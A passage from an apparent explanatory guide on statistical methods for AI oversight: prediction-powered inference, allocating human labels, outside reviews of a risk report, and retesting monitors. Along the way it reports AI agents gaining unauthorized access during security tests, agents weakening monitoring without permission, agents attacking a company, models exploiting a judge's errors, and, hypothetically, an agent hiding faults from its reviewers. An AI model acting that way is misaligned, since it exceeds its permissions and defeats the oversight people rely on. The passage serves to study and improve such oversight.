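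Neither kind of reading covers outputs that nobody collected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a gap in a search for cases where Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had relied on an AI agent to find those transcripts, and the agent missed a set that contained a fourth incident. Staff found that set while gathering records for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

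Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four again is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so they may be more like one another than like any incidents the search missed. Planting 50 varied examples among the transcripts would give a much better estimate of what share of incidents such a search catches.

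### Correcting a model's count

A model can also label every output, which gives a rate directly. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a model to judge real sessions with coding agents. The model found severe cases of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of 4,990 public sessions.

With that many sessions, chance could shift the figure by about 0.4 points either way. The judge's mistakes could matter more. If it wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sessions, about half of the reported cases would be false. Zhang refined the judge's instructions to avoid false alarms about severe cases, but that can't rule them out.

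Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), uses a small number of human labels to correct such a count. The model labels everything, and people label a random sample. The corrected rate is

model's rate on everything + (people's rate − model's rate, both on the sample)

Suppose the model flags 6% of the shop's 100,000 outputs, and engineers label 500 chosen at random:

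| | Engineers say bad | Engineers say fine |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 28 | 2 |
| Model doesn't flag it | 8 | 462 |

The engineers found 36 bad outputs (7.2%), and the model flagged 30 (6%). The model's rate is therefore 1.2 percentage points too low on the sample, and the corrected estimate for all the outputs is 6 + 1.2 = 7.2%.

The engineers' sample alone would also have given 7.2%, but with more uncertainty. The method needs people only to measure the model's error, which varies less than the labels themselves. To calculate the interval, count each output as 1 if only the engineers call it bad, −1 if only the model does, and 0 if they agree. The margin of error is

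1.96 × √(variance of these differences ÷ 500 + variance of the model's labels ÷ 100,000)

The variances are about 0.0199 and 0.0564, so the margin is 1.2 points and the interval runs from 6.0% to 8.4%. With the human labels alone, the margin would be 2.3 points, and the engineers would have to label about 1,660 outputs to match the corrected estimate's margin.

A poor model can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the model flags 30 outputs in the sample but is right about only 8 of them and misses 28 others. The corrected rate is still 7.2%, but the margin grows to 2.8 points, which is wider than with no model. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the model's labels a weight chosen from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the model out. The best weight here is about 0.2, which reduces the margin to 2.2 points.

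The correction also assumes that the engineers' labels are right. If engineers tend to miss the same faults as the model, the estimate will be too low and the interval won't show it. They should therefore label the sample without seeing the model's labels. If they catch only 80% of the planted faults and raise few false alarms, the true rate is probably closer to 7.2% ÷ 0.8 = 9%.

The method doesn't work well for very rare faults. If one output in 1,000 is bad, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. The engineers and the model might then agree on every label, and the formula would give a margin close to zero even though the sample contained almost no information about these faults. The shop would do better to read the highest-scored outputs and use the 3 ÷ n limit for the rest.

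### Where the next check should go

A shop with several kinds of output must also decide how to divide its human labels among them. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, build on a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. The number of labels for each kind should be proportional to

√(importance × difficulty ÷ cost per label)

A question's difficulty here means how much of the variation in people's labels the model's labels can't explain. In a 68-question survey that Ye and colleagues studied, the hardest question was about ten times as difficult as the easiest. If the two are equally important and cost the same to label, the hardest should therefore get about three times as many human labels.

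Nobody knows beforehand how difficult each question is, so the method estimates this as labels come in. Each human label improves the estimate for one question and shows how far the model can be trusted on it. The next label goes wherever it might reduce the total error most for its cost. This choice favors questions with few labels so far, because the possible reduction there is less certain.

On simulated data, this matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer human labels. On the real survey, it saved at most 4.5%, which would hardly justify a new system. The gains were larger in scenarios that Ye and colleagues constructed so that importance, cost and difficulty all varied. Errors there were up to 40% lower than with an even split. The shop could get much of that benefit with simple arithmetic. If an error in the refund rate matters 25 times as much as one in the rate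 for product descriptions, refunds should get five times as many labels.

In oversight, unlike in surveys, an agent may hide one kind of fault well enough to fool both the engineers and the labeling model. They would then agree on nearly everything, and the rule would treat that kind of output as easy and send fewer checks there. The shop should set a minimum number of checks for every kind of output, however easy it looks.

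### What outside reviewers found insufficient

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. One of its claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to be present because the company's own assessment did not find it. The strength of that argument depends on how well the assessment can detect such misalignment.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned before an audit. If the audit would catch half of misaligned models and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If it would catch 95% of them, the chance falls to about 0.6%. The audit report could read the same in both cases, so a reader needs to know how the audit performed on models with planted misbehavior.

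Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

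Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. METR had objected to an earlier Anthropic argument on similar grounds. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

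Outside reviewers also depend on the records they receive. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarizes an investigation by Redwood Research and METR into an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyze roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, but the model repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and was overconfident. Some major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. A company that plans to use a model for such work should also test it on incomplete records and count how often it points out that something is missing.

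### When to test again

The shop should repeat the comparison whenever it changes a model, even if the new one is better. Engineers who corrected the old model's mistakes may overrule the new one when it is right. A more capable agent may also be harder to watch. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

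Reviewers change as well. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, practice removed most of the benefit of seeing a model's evidence. Long use could also make engineers careless, especially if the model has been right for months. The shop can check for this by planting a few faults in ordinary work, as long as someone removes them before release.

A new test is most urgent when the judge's verdicts are first used as training rewards. The model being trained may then learn to exploit the judge's errors, as in Wang's experiment. A correction calculated before training would no longer apply, because the gap between the judge's labels and the truth would have grown. The shop needs new human labels from each stage of training, and it must not train on them.

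A small weekly check can show when a full test is due. Suppose a team's engineers label 100 random outputs a week and normally disagree with the model on 2% of them. If the team investigates whenever they disagree on five or more, it will do so needlessly about one week in 20. If the true disagreement rate rises to 6%, the check has a 72% chance of catching the change in the first week and a 92% chance within two. It would not catch a model that had learned to fool the engineers too, so the team still needs to plant faults and run the test with misleading models.
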